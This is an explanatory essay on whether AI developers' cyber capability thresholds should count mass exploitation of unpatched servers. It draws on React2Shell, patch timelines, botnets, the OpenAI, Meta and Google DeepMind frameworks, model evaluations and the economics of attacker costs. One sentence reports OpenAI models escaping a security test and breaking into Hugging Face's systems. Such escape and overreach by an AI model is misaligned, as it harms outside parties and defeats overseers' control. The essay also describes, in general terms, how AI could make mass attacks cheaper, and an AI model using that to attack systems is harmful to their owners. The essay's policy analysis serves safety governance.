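# Should mass exploitation of unpatched systems count as a dangerous AI cyber capability?

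## Unpatched systems, mass attacks and what a cyber threshold is for

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which commit them in advance to extra precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as hacking or helping with biological or chemical weapons. The level of ability at which the precautions start is called a capability threshold. Several developers define their hacking threshold by what a model can do against well-defended systems. Yet much of the harm that hackers have done came from using one flaw against every reachable machine that had it, as with the logging library Log4j in 2021 and the file-transfer product MOVEit in 2023. People disagree about whether skill at this cruder kind of attack should also be enough for a model to meet the threshold.

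### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found one in React, a free library for building websites, and reported it to Meta's scheme for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December they and the React developers had a fix, which they checked with hosting companies and the makers of related software. According to the timeline in React (2025), the developers released the fix and disclosed the flaw together on 3 December. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-55182 in the public catalogue of known flaws, a score of 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the nickname React2Shell.

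The mistake was that a server running React turned data from a visitor's browser into program objects without checking it well enough, so a specially built request could make the server run the sender's code. One such request is enough, as Sophos explained in *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* (2025), and the sender needs no password.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a fix exists. An n-day (some writers say one-day) is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix available, that remains open on machines without the fix. The label depends on when someone exploits the flaw, not on how subtle the flaw is. In 2025 at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, as a zero-day, and three more began using it after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security's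 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

From 3 December React2Shell was an n-day, and anyone could use the fix to look for the flaw. Comparing the old and new versions of a program usually shows where the flaw was, as the Hindustan Times explained in a report on attackers who automate the comparison. The attacker then still needs an exploit, the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. On 4 December the security company Rapid7 (2025) knew of no working public exploit. Several people had posted supposed exploits, but nobody had verified any, and Rapid7 expected broad attacks soon after a working one appeared.

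*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs the compromise of one server almost hour by hour. On the afternoon of 5 December, Japanese time, an intruder installed a cryptocurrency miner. Over the next two days, other intruders added more miners, backdoors and a remote-control program. More than 100 internet addresses sent requests that looked like attempts to exploit the React2Shell flaw. One intruder replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch. The owner learned of the attacks on the evening of 7 December, and only because a user reported that warning.

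The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw it repairs. For React2Shell it was two days at most, and the French technology site Clubic, in *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants*, puts the first attacks within hours of disclosure. Across all the flaws that Google's researchers track, the average gap was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, Help Net Security reports. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates minus 7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is released. But a few zero-days that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull the mean below zero even if most flaws are first attacked after the fix, so the average doesn't show how long the owner of an ordinary web server has to install a patch.

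The attackers in JPCERT/CC's case don't seem to have chosen the server because of who owned it. Mass exploitation means using one or a few vulnerabilities against many organisations because they are reachable and vulnerable, not because of who they are. Much of the infrastructure for it is in place before any given flaw appears. The operators of RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control), scanned by hand in March and April 2025, probed daily until June, and from July deployed their malware automatically every hour. When React2Shell came out in December, they only had to add it to a collection of flaws that already included one from 2023, according to The Hacker News' *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices* (2026).

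Many systems stayed vulnerable after the patch, and attacks continued for months. On 8 December 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for weak systems, counted over 165,000 vulnerable addresses. By 31 December the count had fallen to about 90,300. These counts are rough. ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025), also dated 8 December, gives less than half of Shadowserver's number, and lists at least 30 organisations with a confirmed break-in. In one week around the end of January 2026, attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw from 1,083 addresses, two of which accounted for 56 percent of attempts, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious NGINX Configurations Enable Large-Scale Web Traffic Hijacking Campaign* (2026). In April, four months after the patch, the Russian magazine Xakep reported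 in *Проблема React2Shell используется для автоматической кражи учетных данных* (2026) that Cisco researchers had found a control panel whose operators had taken over 766 servers in 24 hours.

TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports, citing the security firm CloudSEK, that a single campaign entered more than 19,000 servers in ten days in November 2026, eleven months after the fix was released. The operators watched the public logs of newly issued web certificates to catch applications as they went online, which suggests that people were still adding vulnerable servers while others were being patched or retired. Patching late also may not secure a server that an attacker has already entered. Stolen passwords and keys keep working until the owner revokes them, as Clubic points out, and in this campaign the operators had also left an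 access key behind for later use.

Some serious flaws attract many attacks but, at least at first, no publicly known break-ins. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation, which maintains a programming language widely used for websites, patched two flaws together called PHP2Shell. Upgrades surged for two days and then fell sharply. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that nearly a week after disclosure, the scanning company Censys still counted 32.5 million services on vulnerable versions, and most servers were running a version last updated four years earlier. (Censys relies on the version number each server reports, which is often wrong.) One laboratory's decoy machines recorded more than 50,000 attack requests. But on 26 October SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no publicly known break-in at a real organisation. Denis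 Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs distinguished between three things that are often confused, namely a large number of attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and an exploit that works across many differently configured servers. Only the last allows mass exploitation, and a count of vulnerable machines is a poor estimate of how many it will compromise.

### Soft and hardened, broad and deep

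A soft target is a system open to known attacks because it is unpatched, misconfigured or unmonitored. A hardened target is patched, requires strong authentication (such as a password plus a code from a phone), divides its network into zones so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into the next, and has people monitoring it. No agreed standard separates the two. Several developers refer to security "best practice" in their thresholds, but there is limited consensus on what that is, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

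Patching is one of several things that make a system hard to attack. A fully patched server is still easy to break into if its administrator's password is for sale. The Hindustan Times reports that the break-ins Google's threat researchers described in November 2026 relied on stolen passwords as well as missing patches.

Even a hardened target can be unpatched, because careful organisations go through unpatched periods again and again, though usually briefly. Suppose a bank with an excellent security team ran the React software affected by React2Shell. It would have been open to attack from 3 December until someone had updated, rebuilt and restarted its applications, which might have taken three days. Other systems stay unpatched indefinitely. When refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets failed in cyberattacks in October 2026, Danfoss, the manufacturer, said that most were older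 models that no longer received patches. An attacker who scans at the right moment would find the bank and the supermarket equally open. Once inside the bank, however, the attacker would face separate network zones, alarms and staff on duty, while the supermarket may have none of these.

Attacks differ in breadth, the number of organisations a campaign enters, and in depth, the amount of control it gains inside each. A campaign looks broader when people count machines instead of organisations. The November 2026 campaign reached at least 19,000 machines, but Clubic reports that it affected more than 400 organisations. An attack that installs a cryptocurrency miner is shallow, since the miner mostly just uses the owner's processor time and electricity. In a deep attack on an office network, the intruder gains control of a domain administrator account, which controls the organisation's whole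 Windows network.

Attackers who break into thousands of servers can then push further into the networks of the most valuable victims. The operators whom Cisco's researchers found were collecting database passwords, cloud keys and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. According to Xakep, these give access to cloud accounts, payment systems and the rest of the victim's network. In November the attackers ranked what they had stolen by its estimated value.

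### What a threshold does

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes their common "if-then" logic, in which the developer takes further measures if a model reaches a stated ability. In practice, the developer first tests whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If so, it then decides whether the model, with safeguards added, is safe enough to release or train further.

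The measures are burdensome. The developer assesses the model more closely. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor and filter inputs and outputs, and limit access to vetted customers. It may tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any monitoring. It may also hold back the release or pause development.

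This is why a developer wants the threshold neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, the developer pays for protections against a danger that has not arrived, and those protections hinder defenders, who need much the same skills as attackers. Security departments routinely work out what a patch fixed and which of their servers still lack it. If the threshold is too high, the safeguards come after the first serious misuse, and if the developer has already published the model's weights, it cannot take them back.

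Frameworks also aim at a narrow class of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum reserves them for catastrophic harm, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and for cases where the model adds something that existing tools do not. This addition is called uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model that the same attacker could not do without it. The uplift requirement is a problem for anyone who wants mass exploitation to count, because RondoDox's operators were deploying malware hourly with ordinary scripts.

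Thresholds come in several types, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them by what the developer specifies. Suppose the worry is mass exploitation. With a capability threshold the developer names an ability, for instance turning a newly published patch into a working exploit and running it unaided against thousands of servers, and tests for it. With an outcome threshold the developer describes an event, such as ten thousand organisations losing their customer records through one flaw in a week. Its tests then have to establish whether the model could "uniquely enable" such an event, in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and how far it would bring an attacker towards it. With a risk threshold the developer fixes a level of probability or severity that it will not accept and estimates whether releasing the model would exceed it. (There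 are also compute thresholds, set by the computing power that went into training. They are the easiest to measure and a weak guide to danger.)

A risk threshold addresses what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate future cyber risk reliably. Outcome thresholds stay close to real harm, but they rely on scenarios that are hard to make both realistic and complete. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, and most developers use them for their thresholds. Of the six firms whose cyber thresholds the Frontier Model Forum tabulates, only Meta uses outcomes. A capability is still a proxy for harm, and how well it tracks harm depends a good deal on the anchor, which is what the developer measures the ability against: a hardened target, a number of weak ones, or an amount of damage.

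Suppose a model cannot break into a well-run bank, however long it tries, but can break into ten thousand neglected servers in a day. If the threshold is defined by attacks on hardened targets, the model may fall below it, and its developer could release it with only the usual safeguards. Should the threshold allow that?

One view is that only the ability to defeat hardened targets should count. Another is that automated exploitation of many weak targets should count too, under its own threshold. A third is that the developer should go by total expected harm, whatever the kind of target, adding up the probability of each possible outcome times its loss.

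## The view that only hardened targets should count

People who hold this view would place below the threshold a model that can break into neglected servers but not a bank, because they think the threshold is meant for attacks on hardened targets like banks. No large developer follows this rule throughout, but several include parts of it in their frameworks, alongside conditions that don't mention the target's defences.

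### How developers word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Five of those companies set the following conditions.

| Threshold | Conditions that involve strong defences | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Or it automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
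| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, it develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only a goal, it carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | It automates the whole compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example "Fully patched, MFA-protected" | None |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | It finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | None |
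| Meta, Cyber 3 | None | It causes widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams" |
| Microsoft, High | None | It helps an attacker of low to medium skill mount "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | It enables a well-funded expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets | Or it helps a low-skilled attacker "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities" |
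| Amazon | None | It helps a moderately skilled attacker discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | It significantly enhances or automates "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |

(MFA is multi-factor authentication, a login that takes more than a password.)

Some of this wording is changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The High and Critical levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting that framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In September OpenAI applied the 2025 wording to its newest model. Late that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress.

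OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to counting only hardened targets. Both ways of reaching it involve hardened systems and require something new, either a zero-day or a novel strategy. OpenAI considers new methods the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model that used only n-days would stay below Critical however many servers it entered. Meta's Cyber 1 also excludes n-days, because its target is a fully patched network, which has none open. Under Cyber 3, Meta accepts that many modest losses can add up to a severe one, but only when the method is fraud.

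OpenAI's High level leaves more room to count mass exploitation of unpatched systems. A model reaches that level by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which OpenAI says it could do either by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A flaw that is open on tens of thousands of servers is surely relevant to an attacker's operations. OpenAI's concern at this level is "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which is close to a description of mass exploitation by AI.

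Elsewhere, the company reads the condition more narrowly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a coding model, every past incident of severe harm the company examined required skill at discovering advanced exploits, as well as automation and consistency. The company also rates flaws in web applications as less relevant than flaws deeper in the operating system. React2Shell was a flaw in web software, and the attackers who used it didn't have to discover it, because Lachlan Davidson already had.

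OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the High and Critical wording as Tiers 2 and 3. An example for Tier 1, the lowest, is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The Tier 2 examples combine a larger volume of attacks with some technical novelty, so greater volume alone may not qualify as Tier 2. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected to the word "automating", because a model could make human attackers far more productive well before it automated their work.

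Microsoft's Critical level is unusual. A model that let a beginner exploit React2Shell would seem to meet its first condition, which requires neither a hardened target nor a new flaw. Read literally, this condition is easier to meet than Microsoft's High level, which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks. How easy it is to meet depends largely on what Microsoft means by "major" vulnerabilities.

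Amazon and Anthropic don't mention hardened targets, but their conditions have a similar effect. Amazon counts only new vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts sophisticated and destructive attacks, and its examples are chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. A script that runs last month's exploit against every server on the internet is none of these. The Frontier Model Forum observes that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Many of these thresholds therefore exclude mass exploitation at least as much because the flaws are already known as because the targets are weak.

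### OpenAI's use of High and Critical in 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had met the minimum scores OpenAI set on three kinds of test. OpenAI calls these minimum scores canary thresholds.

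None of the three tests involved a hardened target. One was a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. In another, CVE-Bench, the model attacked copies of real web applications with known flaws, without a description of the flaw or access to the source code. In the third, the model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end on a simulated network with no defenders or monitoring to interrupt it. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. It scored 87 percent on that test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. So the High rating seems to have depended partly on how reliably a model could exploit flaws that OpenAI's experts considered fairly straightforward.

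Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, also examined GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios in the company's CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* therefore calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture".

When a model is labelled High, OpenAI must tighten the security around it, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and set up automatic monitors that sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI predicted in *Cyber Safety* that this rerouting would affect a very small portion of traffic.

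A Critical rating is supposed to be far more disruptive. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

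Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI linked the pause both to the threshold and to an incident shortly before, in which other OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the threshold alone.

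OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built a complete attack from them. Opening a prepared file in the browser was enough to let the model run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

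Irregular also tested Astra, in cooperation with OpenAI, and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the label. One of Irregular's test suites, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none in the hardest group. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

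Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has two meanings here. A browser is hardened if its makers have built in barriers that contain an attack. For an organisation, the word also covers alarms and the people who respond to them. A model that can break the browser may still set off those alarms. Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding them, succeeding in 52 percent of Irregular's evasion tests compared with Sol's 51 percent, although it succeeded every time in the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's first Critical condition concerns zero-days in hardened systems and does not require breaking into a guarded organisation. The browser and operating-system results fit that condition best, though whether a few such systems amount to "many" is a matter of judgment.

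Better wording might not settle such disputes soon. The Frontier Model Forum found only limited consensus on security "best practice" and suggests that the industry may also have to agree on what "state of the art" security means. It adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. If defenders use AI to improve their protection, a model will need more skill to reach a threshold based on hardened targets, even though thousands of neglected servers are still just as easy to enter.

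### The case for the hardened target

A full defence of counting only hardened targets needs five claims. OpenAI's framework contains versions of several of them, but no developer sets out the whole argument.

**Free tools can already break into weak targets, so AI adds little.** Long before capable AI models existed, a beginner could download Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, and try one on every server that answered. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning attackers could not cause it with existing tools, and it suggests comparing against the tools of 2021. Amazon likewise counts only help that goes beyond public research and tools. On this argument, a threshold based on weak targets would mostly capture what scripts can already do.

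OpenAI's test also counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not have produced it at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker. An old kind of attack could therefore qualify if a model made it a hundred times cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat a model that helps many novices a little, as opposed to one that enables a single attacker to do something enormous. Whether AI makes mass exploitation cheaper or faster, or enables new people to do it, is an empirical question.

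**The systems whose failure would be catastrophic are well defended.** OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cryptocurrency miner on a neglected web server falls far short of that. An attack on a power grid or a large bank might not, but their owners presumably protect them. If so, a model that can't get past strong defences can't do catastrophic damage, whatever it does to other systems.

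The obvious objection is that critical systems can be poorly defended. The refrigeration controllers that failed in French supermarkets were part of the food supply, and most no longer received patches. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. The list covers cybersecurity in general, so it doesn't establish how vulnerable hospitals or waterworks are, but it gives little reason to presume they are safe.

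A supporter of the view can reply that breaking in is not enough to cause a blackout. An attacker also has to understand the grid's equipment and take control of it, which is difficult even if the first server was unpatched. That is a fair reply for power grids, but it works less well for a hospital, where locking staff out of ordinary office computers can be enough to disrupt care. The supporter could also add a rule that attacks on critical systems always count, however weak their defences. Microsoft's High level already works roughly like that. But such a rule judges an attack by how much depends on the target rather than by how well the target is defended.

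The argument also depends on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold in its Preparedness Framework. An attacker might cause $1 billion in losses without breaking into any hardened system. Whether that met the threshold would depend on whether thousands of break-ins through the same flaw count as a single incident.

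**Owners of weak systems can protect them by installing the patch.** No patch exists yet for a zero-day, which is why Meta's Cyber 2 concerns flaws that a model exploits "before defenders can find and patch them". It seems reasonable to keep the strictest safeguards for attacks that victims cannot defend against, and to rely on ordinary maintenance for the rest.

How well patching works as a remedy depends on how fast people can apply the patch, which can be measured. They had at most two days with React2Shell, and the oldest refrigeration controllers had no patch. Who is responsible for the harm is a separate question that measurement can't settle. When a shop leaves its server unpatched and loses its customers' records, much of the harm falls on the customers, who couldn't have patched the server. OpenAI's criteria cover harms that people feel immediately as well as those that nobody can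 remedy, so the existence of a patch doesn't by itself exclude a danger.

**A low threshold would be crossed at once and then ignored.** If breaking into neglected servers were enough, every new model might qualify, and the staff who assess them would come to treat the result as a formality. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm on similar grounds, saying it wants the gravest risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

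Events after February 2026 only partly support this. By the summer, High no longer distinguished OpenAI's newest models from one another, since GPT-5.6 Sol was at that level too. Yet OpenAI reports that it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a company can keep acting on a threshold that its models routinely reach. A demanding threshold may also be reached quickly. The forum post on the 2025 framework called Critical "extremely high", but OpenAI declared a model Critical less than seven months after it first treated one as High.

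The post also gives a reason to be patient about misuse. Small-scale misuse will probably happen before large-scale misuse, and people will probably notice it, so a company that runs a model on its own servers can then withdraw it. This is reassuring if attackers build up slowly, but less so if someone can use a single flaw against thousands of servers in a few days. It also doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

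**Safeguards that come too early take tools away from defenders.** This objection is strongest against a threshold for n-days, which security departments deal with every day. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its monitors might stop tasks with no obvious connection to security.

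The comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that the burden of a threshold depends less on where it is set than on what the developer does when a model reaches it. For that model, OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests and left most users alone. A developer could attach similarly light measures to a threshold for weak targets and keep the heavy ones for Critical. If it used the heavy ones at both levels, small organisations would probably suffer most, because they own many of the neglected servers and are less likely than large security companies to be approved as testers.

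## The view that mass exploitation of weak targets should count

Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, introduced a threshold for attacks on weak targets in May 2024 and dropped it in September 2025. This threshold is the clearest precedent for the view that such attacks should count, although it did not require a model to attack many victims.

### Google DeepMind's cyber levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on capability thresholds that the company calls "critical capability levels". To choose them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 had two levels for hacking. A model would reach cyber autonomy level 1 if it was "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". It would reach cyber enablement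 level 1 if it let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

The company acknowledged that people with little expertise could already harm poorly secured organisations. It counted these attacks anyway because automation would make them much cheaper and let attackers carry them out at scale.

Scale appears only in that explanation. Read literally, the level covers a model that can attack one badly run school from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind seems to have assumed that such a model could also attack many targets, which is reasonable, since a program that needs no human help with one school can move on to the next. It also can't have meant the level to cover the automation that botnet operators already had. When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks it covered as "beyond the reach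 of present-day models", and criminals had by then spent years using scripts to find and infect weak servers.

In February, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept the autonomy level but reworded it. A model now reached the level if attackers could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. Full automation became one example, so a model that still needed a person to approve each step could qualify. The new version also dropped the word "opportunistic", so an attack on a particular clinic counted as much as an attack on whichever clinic happened to be exposed. Its examples of end-to-end attacks were deleting or stealing critical information and destroying or disabling key systems, so installing a cryptocurrency miner on someone's web server would probably not be enough.

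The other level, renamed cyber uplift level 1, covered high-impact attacks, meaning attacks on well-secured organisations or ones with large, predictable effects on critical infrastructure. For this level, the model had to cut the attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. The company gave no such figure for "drastically".

For both levels, Google DeepMind recommended protecting the model's weights at the second of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Its reason for not recommending more was also much the same. Defenders would benefit from such models too, so the net harm from a theft was unclear. So in early 2025 the company did not consider weak targets less worthy of protection than strong ones, at least when it came to theft of the weights.

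Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has no level for attacks on weak targets. The only remaining cyber level applies to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. The framework no longer explains what makes an attack high-impact.

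Google DeepMind gave no specific reason for removing the cyber level. When it dropped a separate category for autonomous models in version 2.0, it explained why in a footnote, but version 3.0 has no such note about the cyber level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) came closest to giving a reason in the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance, and that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

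Perhaps the company decided that attacks on weak organisations were not a critical threat. Or it may have thought the new wording already covered them, since many small break-ins could add up to harm at severe scale. The wording covers them only if a campaign of small break-ins counts as a "high impact" attack. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that its cyber risk modelling focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. It had studied several examples and asked specialists to estimate the cost of each step. This suggests that in practice the company starts with individual grave attacks and not with the total harm from many minor ones.

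Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the same cyber wording but adds a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a tracked level, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but does not have to make the fuller argument for safety that a critical level requires. So far the tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might evade human control, but Google DeepMind may extend it to other risks. Mass exploitation seems an obvious candidate, particularly if the company removed the old level because it thought the harm was real but not severe.

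Under version 3.1, a model that reaches neither kind of level counts as an acceptable risk for release, although Google also applies general safeguards outside these rules. A model that could break into ten thousand neglected servers but not a bank might therefore pass. Google's models are getting closer to the remaining cyber level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own disclosure, reports that the model reached the cyber alert threshold, an early warning that Google sets slightly below the critical level. That result does not show whether the model would have met the abandoned level for weak targets.

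### Why breadth might matter

Google DeepMind gave only a sentence or two of reasons for its old level, but a much fuller case can be made. An attacker who wants money will choose the easiest target that pays. Attackers leave many small organisations alone because attacking them is hardly worth the time.

Suppose a criminal spends a fixed amount developing an exploit and then $400 of labour on each victim, working out what the server is for, finding something valuable and turning it into money. Victims who would yield $100 are unprofitable to attack, however bad their security. If a model cuts the labour to $5 per victim, they all become worth attacking. Cheaper labour therefore lets each campaign reach more victims, whereas a cheaper exploit makes more campaigns worthwhile. There may be far more $100 victims than $500 ones, so a moderate fall in cost could cause a large rise in attacks.

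Some steps of a mass attack still need more human labour than others. Botnets such as RondoDox already break into machines automatically, but the steps after the break-in are harder to script because every organisation arranges its systems differently. The attackers who entered more than 19,000 servers in ten days ranked what they had stolen by estimated value, which suggests they could not follow up every break-in. An AI agent that could explore each network on its own might remove that limit, and thousands of organisations would then suffer what only the most valuable victims suffer now.

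Attacks that hit many organisations at once can also cause more disruption than the same number spread over time. Suppose ransomware disables organisations that cannot recover without outside specialists, who can restore 50 a week. If 100 organisations go down at once, they wait one week on average and lose 100 weeks of work in total. If 1,000 go down at once, they wait ten weeks on average and lose 10,000 weeks in total, which is a hundred times the disruption from ten times as many victims. If the same 1,000 attacks were spread evenly over a year, there would be about 19 a week and hardly any queue.

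Mass exploitation tends to produce the first pattern, because one flaw becomes usable everywhere at about the same time. However, the calculation assumes that victims cannot repair their own systems and that no extra help arrives. It also applies only to attacks that stop people working, which excludes, for example, a thousand cryptocurrency miners that could go unnoticed for months.

Attacks on weak organisations can also harm people outside them. A clinic with one part-time technician may be the only one in its district, and a school holds records about children who had no say in how it protects those records. Some weak organisations supply strong ones. The intruders who stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013 first got in with a login taken from a refrigeration contractor. Someone who breaks into ten thousand small firms will probably find a few with access to a bank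 or a government department, without having to choose them in advance.

Supporters can also argue that a model will presumably be able to break into neglected servers before it can break into banks. If breaking into many weak systems is enough to cause great harm, the first such harm could come while the model is still well below a threshold defined by hardened targets, and its developer might have added few safeguards by then.

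That danger depends on how developers apply their thresholds. A cautious developer can start its safeguards early under almost any wording, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer under commercial pressure could put them off on the grounds that its model had never broken into a well-defended system.

### Measuring danger by the attacker's costs

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which presents a method for measuring danger by cost. They argue that the main risk from advanced AI in hacking is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages that have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases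 the speed and scale of attacks. Throughput uplift is close to what supporters of this view worry about.

Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks in a similar way, phase by phase. An attacker first gathers information about the target, then prepares malware and exploits, delivers them, breaks in, installs something to keep access, controls it remotely, and steals or destroys what he came for. Making a phase cheaper saves the attacker much only if that phase was a large share of the total cost. If preparing the tools accounts for 60 percent of an attack's cost and breaking in for 5 percent, a model that makes breaking in free saves the attacker just 5 percent.

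Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website with traffic) and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of past intrusions. None of the seven is specifically for known flaws that victims have failed to patch, although the malware type includes WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that spread through such a flaw. Their data on AI misuse come from skilled hacking groups that Google already tracks, many of which spy for governments. Such groups may use AI quite differently from a criminal who wants as many victims as possible.

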